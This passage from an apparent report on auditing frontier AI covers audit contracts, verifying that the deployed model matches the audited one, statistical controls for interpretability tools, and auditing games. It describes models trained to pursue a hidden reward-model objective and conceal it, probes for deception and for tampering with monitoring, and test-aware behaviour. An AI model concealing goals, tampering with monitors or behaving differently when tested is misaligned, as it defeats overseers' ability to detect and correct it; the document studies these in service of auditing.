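A common format makes it easier to compare such statements across auditors and companies. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. But a standard form can't show whether an auditor had enough access to support a particular claim. An auditor could fill it in correctly after a black-box test and still have no evidence about the model's internals.

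Some evidence will always be too sensitive to publish, so the agreement should name someone outside the project who receives the complete findings. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board will receive all of Transluce's findings, including those on internal-only models. The committee can compare the full findings with the published version, question the auditors, and press the company to fix a problem that the public can't yet hear about. But its members sit on the board of the foundation behind the company they oversee, and outsiders can't see whether they acted on what they read.

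A legislative committee would have less reason to protect the company. It could question the auditors and the developer in private, and it could change the law if their answers were poor. It would also need secure rooms, staff who can read a technical report, and members who don't leak. Developers will resist sending their training secrets to politicians, with some justification. A workable compromise would be to send the legislature the findings, the list of refusals and the unredacted reasoning about risk, but share the details of training methods only with the board committee and the auditors.

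The contract should also set a timetable for publication. It might give the developer two weeks to request redactions, require a written reason for each, and let the auditors publish if the developer misses the deadline. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure periods before publication. A short delay lets a company fix a dangerous flaw before it becomes public, but an open-ended delay could keep the findings from the public until the model has been in use for months.

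## Showing that the audited model is the model in use

Auditors with good access and a fair contract can still examine a different model from the one people end up using. An audit needs a fixed copy of the model, often weeks before release, but engineers may keep changing it until the day it is released. For example, Anthropic's white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 used an early checkpoint.

### How the two models come apart

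A developer may continue training after the auditors take their copy, sometimes to fix a fault the auditors reported. It may also compress the model to make it cheaper to run, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 200 at 4 bits, so the compressed copy needs fewer chips.

Other changes can affect a model's behaviour without altering its weights. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of every conversation in its apps. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these updates do not apply to the programming interface that other companies build on, so the same weights can run under different instructions. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that, according to Anthropic's June system card for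 Fable, the model's behaviour would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier AI. An auditor who studied only the weights would not have found this, because a separate classifier triggered it.

Even the software that runs a model can change its replies. Willison (2025) describes a botched upgrade that degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, although Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A service may also run several versions at once, for instance while it gradually moves users to a new one, or when a filter sends some requests to an older model, as with Fable.

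### Which findings survive a change

Further training is the biggest threat to an interpretability finding. It can rotate the direction that a probe reads. If the direction rotates by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up only half the signal, because cos 60° = 0.5. More deceptive replies then fall below the probe's threshold, so the model appears less deceptive than it is.

Compression mostly adds rounding errors, which matter for cases near the threshold. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, so a feature's label should usually still hold. But the feature may be active more or less often and may affect the model's behavior differently, so any claim about how often the model misbehaves needs new evidence.

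Several results suggest that auditors should not assume a finding about one version of a model holds for another. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method, Activation-DiFR, that compares compact fingerprints of activations. Using two output tokens, it can distinguish a compressed 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Compression therefore detectably changes the activations, though this doesn't show that a probe would stop working. The retraining studies that Casper and colleagues cite, and the rise in test-driven choices from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, show that behaviour can change between versions too.

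None of these results comes from running one fixed probe on two versions of a model. Many directions probably still work after light fine-tuning, but auditors can check this. Suppose a detector caught 120 of 200 known cases of tampering on the old version. If it catches only 60 when the auditors run the same 200 transcripts through the new version, its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 30%. Then 5,000 clean runs rule out only a tampering rate above 1 in 500, whereas at the old sensitivity they ruled out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

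### Committing to a hash of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer hashes the model's weights before the audit and deposits the hash with a third party. Anyone who later receives a file can hash it and check whether the result matches the deposited hash.

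A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it does not show which file a service is running. Outsiders have to trust the developer's staff and its deployment software for that. The auditors should compute the hash themselves, in the same job that loads the weights for analysis, because a hash copied from an email may belong to another file.

Hashing a terabyte of weights takes only about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The main problem is false alarms. Saving identical weights in a different file format changes the hash, so both sides need to agree on one format.

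The hash should cover the system prompt, tools, filters, routing rules, numerical precision and serving software as well as the weights. The developer can list these in a file called a manifest, with a hash for each, and then hash the manifest. The developer should add a secret random string to a short system prompt before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise test guesses at its text against the published hash.

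### Running the analysis in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to link an audit result to a model when the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test questions. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image. A secure chip measures that image and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is the hardware attestation.
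2. The developer and the auditor check the signature, then send in the encrypted weights and the encrypted audit code and data.
3. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the audit and publishes one result, with a signed statement that ties the result to those hashes.
4. When the service opens, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the published record and stops if they differ. Each reply can carry its own attestation.

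An attestation proves that particular audit code, run on particular weights and data, produced a particular result. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the system also prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version.

Everyone has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon's cloud business in the prototype. Running the audit on several makers' hardware lets each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any maker's hardware could then leak the weights. Enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development.

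The prototype was slow. Running three standard benchmarks on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, it processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics chip (GPU) ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second for $0.12, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, 5,000 runs of about 1,000 tokens each would take a month. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps fivefold on GPUs with built-in enclaves. But the workshop summary describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

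This design would suit only the confirmatory stage of an interpretability audit, when the team already has a fixed analysis to run. The audit code could record activations and apply a probe, but the enclave releases a single summary result, so nobody could browse features and follow up on unexpected findings.

The prototype also compresses the model, so audit results may not apply to the full model. The enclave can attest that the compressed copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues would treat an audit of the copy as a valid approximation. In their tests, the copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge benchmark and the full model 58.9%, partly because the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Even identical scores would not show that a probe works equally well on both.

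### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer can use one to prove that a hidden set of weights produced a particular output. Outsiders can check the proof on their own computers, so they don't have to trust the developer's hardware.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) showed how an entire audit could work this way. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function F of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it computed F correctly. In principle, F could be a probe's score on a set of transcripts.

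The method worked on small models. Auditing cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. The proofs hid the weights but revealed the model's architecture, and they could not show whether someone had tampered with the training data beforehand. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a large model was trained is still far harder than proving what it outputs.

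Proofs that a particular model produced an output have improved quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026). For each request, a GPU then produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply.

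FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model produced a response, can process about 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for the model tested took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. For a model of this size, proving 5,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would occupy one GPU for about 13 hours. Proving 10 million such requests a day would take nearly 1,100 GPUs, so a large service could afford to prove only a sample of its requests.

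The user has to trust the cryptography and the code that checks the proof. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of the system's main guarantees. But the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Someone also has to confirm that the published commitment came from the audited weights. The auditors can do this most simply by computing the commitment from their own copy of the weights.

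FlashProve isn't ready for most audits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for a coding agent's session, and it proves which tokens the model produced but not what its activations were. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

Checks that need less computation may suit a busy service better. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of its whole computation and then opens randomly chosen parts of it for checking. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits when an auditor asks for evidence on a particular point, sampling for services with heavy traffic, and enclaves when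 the parties trust the hardware.

If the developer is honest, the hash provides most of the assurance needed. The most likely error is that someone loads the wrong file, and an automatic comparison of hashes catches that in minutes. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs add most when outsiders have no reason to trust the developer.

### One model from audit to release

Suppose auditors are testing the earlier claim about tampering with monitoring. On March 1 the developer freezes a release candidate and writes the manifest. The auditors hash the weights on the developer's machines and deposit the manifest's hash with the third party that holds their audit plan.

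The audit script hashes the weights whenever it loads them and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the manifest. For each run, it logs the manifest's hash, the hash of the analysis code, the input, the detector's score and the time. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so a missing or edited entry breaks the chain. The auditors deposit the last hash too, because otherwise someone could rebuild the whole log without detection.

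By March 15 the auditors have 5,000 clean runs. The serving team has made a 4-bit copy of the model to save money. They consider it the same model, so they don't think to tell the auditors. But the deployment software blocks the copy because its hash is not on the list of audited weights. The auditors test their detector on the copy using the 200 known cases, and it catches 117 instead of 120. They then repeat the 5,000 runs on the compressed weights, which takes days instead of weeks because the plan and code already exist.

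After release, the auditors draw 300 requests at random from the service's logs and replay them through the audited copy on the developer's machines, so that users' conversations stay there. They can't expect the new outputs to match the logged ones exactly. According to the workshop summary, GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, and some models may route a token through different parts of the network. So the auditors set a tolerance beforehand, using pairs of runs known to come from the same weights and pairs known to come from different weights.

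In this example, 288 of the 300 match. According to the developer's records, a safety filter sent the other 12 to an older model. The audit report should therefore state that its finding doesn't cover about 4% of requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%. If all 300 had matched, the 95% upper bound on the share answered by other models would have been about 1%, by the rule of three.

That figure applies only to the period the requests came from. A fault like the one in Claude Opus 4.1 lasts about a third of a week, so a sample from one day each week could easily miss it. Daily samples would be better, although small ones might still miss a fault that affects few requests.

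### What a valid proof leaves open

Hashes, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can together show that a particular computation ran on a particular model, but not that it was the right analysis or that anyone interpreted its result correctly. If a script reads the wrong layer, the enclave will still sign the result. A detector that crashes silently and flags nothing can produce a valid proof of zero findings. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the usual certificate as proof that a model has some property on a given test dataset, which leaves open whether that dataset resembles real use.

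The audit log reduces the risk of an empty audit because it shows that every planned run took place and records how the detector scored the known cases mixed in.

### When to audit again

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They propose periodic deep assessments, continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, and extra reviews after major changes such as new releases or serious incidents. For an interpretability audit, the rules could look like this:

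| Change since the audit | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training | The whole planned analysis, plus new exploration if training rewarded new kinds of behaviour |
| Compression | The detector's test on known cases, then the planned runs if the claim is about a rate |
| New system prompt or tools | The planned runs under the new conditions; the probes can usually stay the same |
| New filter or routing rule | The spot check, plus an audit of any newly used model that nobody has audited |
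| New serving software | The spot check |
| Serious incident | A review of the claims it casts doubt on, even if every hash still matches |

Most entries in the table require less than a full exploratory audit. Rerunning a fixed analysis takes mainly computing time, and the auditors can save exploration for versions whose training changed substantially. This addresses an objection developers may raise, that they release too often to have every version audited. Anthropic published system cards for three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, and a full exploratory audit of each would strain the small pool of auditors.

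Small updates are harder to handle because each seems too minor to matter, but ten of them can add up to a very different model. The developer should therefore always compare a new version with the last one that auditors examined, not with the previous release.

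## Testing the interpretability tools

A signed audit log can prove that a script read the right activations from the right model, but the pattern the script reports may be meaningless. Several common interpretability tools produce convincing explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. A few checks will catch many of these meaningless results.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

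Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led a network to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues gave an early warning that these maps can mislead. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that looks the same after this change can't be showing what the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result with a famous one from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified places in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Because the researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, a few passed by chance.

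To get the same effect in AI, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The random weights held no information about films, but even a random network gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

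Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of several copies with random weights. As a control, they ran the trained model on random noise in place of word vectors, so the autoencoders had nothing consistent to find.

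They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other examples were ones that activate the feature. Accurate labels produce a high score on this test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, so the score was least informative for the model closest in size to those auditors care about.

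The labels for the random networks were accurate. Features in those networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which made them easy to label and predict. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. By measuring this range, Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones, which they couldn't do with the label score. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. For an auditor, the risk is that a feature labeled "deception" with an excellent score may be active only on the word "lie".

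Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they trained recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, so an auditor using them might miss a hidden goal that is rarely active.

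Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fitted, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

This comparison is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks. The closest matches came from a version whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points but could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for a fully trained autoencoder. They describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

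### Several explanations for the same network

A tool can also find something real in a network but give only one of many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the two aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Someone who asks how a particular network computes XOR would expect a single answer.

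One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

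The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, which are far more complex, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

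Whether this matters to auditors depends on the claim they are testing. To test whether tampering stays rare when they suppress the model's representation of being tested, they need an intervention that works, but not a unique explanation of the network. But suppose auditors conclude that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises harm, when the evidence fits equally well with its recognising the style of a test prompt. These explanations predict different behaviour in real use, so the auditors should look for inputs where the predictions differ, such as a harmful request that doesn't read like a test, and test the model on them.

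Redundancy inside a network can also mislead auditors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. An auditor who switches off only A sees no change and may conclude that A does nothing. The same mistake is possible with B. Forcing either neuron on while the input is off turns the output on, which reveals that neuron's influence. Language models have backup pathways like this, so if switching off a suspicious feature has no effect, that doesn't prove the feature is harmless.

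### How much circuits and features vary

The circuits found in real language models also depend on the data and on the analyst's settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. They used three standard tasks, including choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either.

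Repeating the search on new samples from the same data gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 28 connections each would have about 20 in common at that level. Fresh datasets of the same kind and reworded prompts gave more stable circuits, with overlaps of about 0.8.

The settings mattered much more in one task, where the researchers changed how they combined scores across inputs and how they disabled each connection. One combination produced a circuit with 28 connections, another produced one with 10, and the two circuits shared only three. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy. An auditor who published one of these circuits without mentioning the other would give readers far too much confidence in it.

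The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. It covers one family of fast, approximate methods, and others may do better. But some of the variation would remain even with perfect methods. When the researchers calculated effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the average effect.

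Autoencoder features also vary between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama-3-8B with different random starting points. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. One cause is that a few extremely large activation values dominate the data, and each run uses different features to reconstruct them.

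*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared five kinds of autoencoder and found that individual features often failed to reappear across training runs, but the broader sets of directions they covered mostly did. The stable features also carried most of the useful information. An audit conclusion should therefore not rest on one feature from one training run. Auditors can train a second autoencoder from a different starting point and check whether it supports the same conclusion.

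### Checks to run before trusting a finding

Suppose auditors have trained a probe to detect when a model is planning to tamper with its monitoring. The table lists the checks they should run before relying on the probe.

| Check | What the auditors do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Run the probe on a model that someone has trained to tamper | A probe that never detects anything |
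| Random weights | Repeat the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights | A pattern that comes from the words in the input |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels "tampering" and "harmless" at random and train again | A method that can fit any labels |
| Simple baseline | Train a classifier on the words of the transcripts alone | A complicated tool that adds nothing |
| Held-out data | Test the probe on kinds of task that it wasn't trained on | A probe that learned the quirks of its training tasks |
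| Intervention | Change the activations along the probe's direction, and along random directions by the same amount | A correlation with no effect on behaviour, or an effect that any disturbance would cause |
| Correction for searching | Compare the finding with the best one that the same search produces by chance | A lucky result among thousands |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-weight check into a statistical test. The auditors make B random copies of the model and count how many of them, k, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is then

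p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the real model, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. With 100 copies, p can be as low as 1%.

The researchers used 100 random copies to re-examine three typical probing results. Probes for sentiment in trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random copies only in the middle layers.

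The remaining result concerned a probe that estimates the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations as the model reads their names. In a small Pythia model, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers gave a clearly higher figure. The model had therefore learned some geography beyond its word vectors, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A probe for deception could mislead in the same way if deceptive prompts tend to contain particular words.

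The choice of control matters because each one tests something different. Copies with entirely random weights show whether a finding depends on anything the model learned. Copies that keep the trained word vectors but randomize the other weights show whether the rest of the trained network adds anything. An earlier checkpoint shows whether later training made a difference. The checkpoint comparison may be the most useful in a safety audit, because every large model learns about deception from its training text, and auditors want to know whether later training also taught it to deceive.

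Even an effect that appears repeatedly needs a control, because a flawed method can give the same wrong answer every time. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested claims about the internal workings behind models' explanations of themselves, using one Llama model and two Qwen models. The Llama model showed the largest and most reproducible effect, but the effect failed the shuffled-label control.

The same study shows why the control edits in an intervention check must be the same size as the edit under test. Some of its control edits changed the activations less than half as much, so their weak effects proved little. Suppose that suppressing a model's representation of being tested raises its rate of tampering from 1% to 6%. If suppressing random directions by the same amount raises the rate to 5%, most of the rise probably comes from disrupting the model in general. If the rate stays at 1%,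 the auditors have much better evidence that test awareness was restraining the model.

A finding can pass these controls and still be mislabeled. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends separately testing a prediction that follows from the finding, with a positive control to show that the test can detect the effect. For example, a feature that represents tampering should also be active when the model tampers in a different programming language or by a method absent from the original examples.

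Auditors need to adapt the checks somewhat for natural language autoencoders, the tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, because the explanations these produce are fluent English whether or not they are accurate. The auditors could give a judge one explanation and several transcripts, and measure how often the judge picks the transcript that the explanation came from. They could also count how often the explanations mention graders or tests when the model is handling ordinary conversations. If the rate is about the same as in the audit, the mentions in the audit are weak evidence that the model was thinking about graders or tests.

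Most of these checks take little compute because they reuse recorded activations. Random-weight controls for autoencoders take more, since each random copy needs a new autoencoder. For models with 2 to 8 billion weights, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each autoencoder. On a much larger model, the auditors may have enough compute to run this control only for the layers their conclusions depend on.

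### Searching thousands of features

Suppose the auditors compare transcripts with and without tampering, looking for autoencoder features that are more active in one group. They test 10,000 features and count any with a p-value below 1% as a finding. Even if no feature is related to tampering, they should expect about 100 findings, or 1% of 10,000. A language model will then write a label for each, and some labels will sound alarming. If the auditors repeat the search in 20 layers, the expected number of chance findings rises to 2,000.

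The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%, each of the 10,000 features would need a p-value below 1 in 200,000. This greatly reduces false alarms but can hide a real problem. A feature with a p-value of 1 in 50,000 would miss this threshold, although most auditors would want to know about it.

For a safety audit, a loose first search followed by a test on fresh data is usually better. Suppose 150 features pass the 1% threshold, of which 50 are real and 100 are flukes. The auditors then retest all 150 on transcripts they had set aside. About one fluke will pass again. If the test detects 80% of real features, 40 of those will also pass, leaving about 41 features, one of them false. The retest will also miss ten real features, which the auditors should consider before reporting that they found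 everything.

If auditors have no fresh data, they can shuffle the labels 99 times, rerun the whole search after each shuffle and record the best score. A feature whose score on the real labels beats all 99 has a p-value of 1%, even after allowing for the size of the search. This method also works when many features are active together, which is common in autoencoders.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of AI models trained on biological data, shows how many findings such controls can remove. It tested 141 hypotheses about the models' internal structure, and about 40 gave results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of these passed a first control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. The study reported all 141 results, including about 70 that were clearly negative. If it had reported only the 40 promising ones, readers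 could not have known that most would fail. An audit report should likewise say how many features, layers and settings the auditors tried.

### Writing standards while the tools change

The benchmarks that auditors might use to choose a tool have problems of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the usual test suite for sparse autoencoders. Scores on two of them could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer, as if training made it worse. In one setting, repeated measurements of the same autoencoder gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of their average.

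Most of the other measures could tell very different autoencoders apart but not similar ones. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, several measures ranked a different variant first each time. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version, but was also poor at telling similar designs apart. A standard that required a minimum SAEBench score would therefore give auditors little assurance.

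Researchers are also reconsidering whether they need autoencoders. Autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

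If this work holds up, audits will become easier to repeat. Neurons are fixed parts of the model, so two teams with the same weights will study the same neurons, whereas two autoencoders may produce different features. But neurons still need labels, and an auditor who searches hundreds of thousands of them will find many false patterns. The checks in the table apply to neurons as well as features.

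For this reason, a standard should specify the checks and leave the choice of tool to the auditors. A rule that made sparse autoencoders compulsory could soon force auditors to use an outdated method. A more durable rule would require auditors to report, for every finding that supports a conclusion, how the tool scored on the audited model and on each control, how large a search produced the finding, and how much the result changed with new data or other reasonable settings.

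*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It argues that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical checks that researchers added to one method at a time. A greater danger is that auditors will choose controls that are easy to pass, such as comparing a probe only with guessing. The standard should therefore set a minimum list of controls and let reviewers ask for more.

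### How much assurance the tools can give

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, developers can put filters on a model, but they discover a jailbreak only when someone finds one that works. Amodei also expected better interpretability to help with high-stakes uses in finance and safety-critical work, where companies avoid AI because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour.

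To block all jailbreaks, researchers would need to know that they hadn't missed any. Autoencoders recover rare features poorly in artificial data, which suggests that current tools are far from providing that assurance. Amodei was describing what might become possible, and his September 2026 proposal for outside evaluators doesn't depend on interpretability alone.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He objected to treating interpretability as the only way to detect deception just because behavioural tests have flaws. He recommended combining interpretability with other methods, such as setting traps for models and training them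 to be more forthcoming.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* noted that someone who finds a deceptive model may need to convince other people, and doubted that evidence from the model's internals would be enough. This problem is especially relevant to audits, because a developer about to release a product could easily dismiss a suspicious feature as mislabelled. The auditors' best answer is to use the feature to find situations in which the model misbehaves, and then show the developer the behaviour.

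Nanda has since emphasised simple tools more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes him as saying that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. He doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either, and he doesn't want the field to scale back its investment.

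In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now prefers work it can test on measurable tasks connected to safety. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about what future tools might achieve, and neither argues that today's tools can certify a model as safe. The experiments on random networks tested particular methods on fairly small models, so they don't settle this disagreement, but they do give auditors good reason to doubt an impressive explanation presented without controls. Controls mostly protect against false findings, so auditors also need models with planted problems to learn how often a tool misses a real problem.

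## Measuring how often auditors find planted problems

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many problems the auditors missed. A planted-problem test addresses this by having one team secretly train a flaw into a model. A second team receives the model and some tools and reports what is wrong with it. The first team knows the flaw, so it can check the report. Repeating the test with many different flaws gives an estimate of the auditors' sensitivity, which is the share of flaws they find. Researchers call the test an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

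### The first auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the first full game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the automated system that rates a language model's answers during training. They instilled this objective by training the model on synthetic documents describing the behaviour, and then trained it to conceal what it was doing. Four human teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that worked. Teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

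People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave them the same model and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The agents could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to keep pursuing its first idea, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

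Anthropic also built a red-teaming agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model and surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agents had missed deliberately poor research and hard-coded test answers, which are among the more dangerous behaviours. Anthropic warned that it had used the original game both to develop the investigating agent and to test it, so the 13% and 42% figures may be unrepresentative.

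Outside auditors need to know how much of this success came from interpretability and how much from the training data, because a developer may grant access to one and refuse the other. Anthropic reports that both were key to winning the game. But the game's training data included documents describing the flaw, so a good search could lead almost straight to it. A problem that arises by accident is unlikely to come with such documents, so the training data probably helped more in the game than it would in a real audit. Training data could still show an auditor which behaviour training had rewarded.

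### What three successes in four can show

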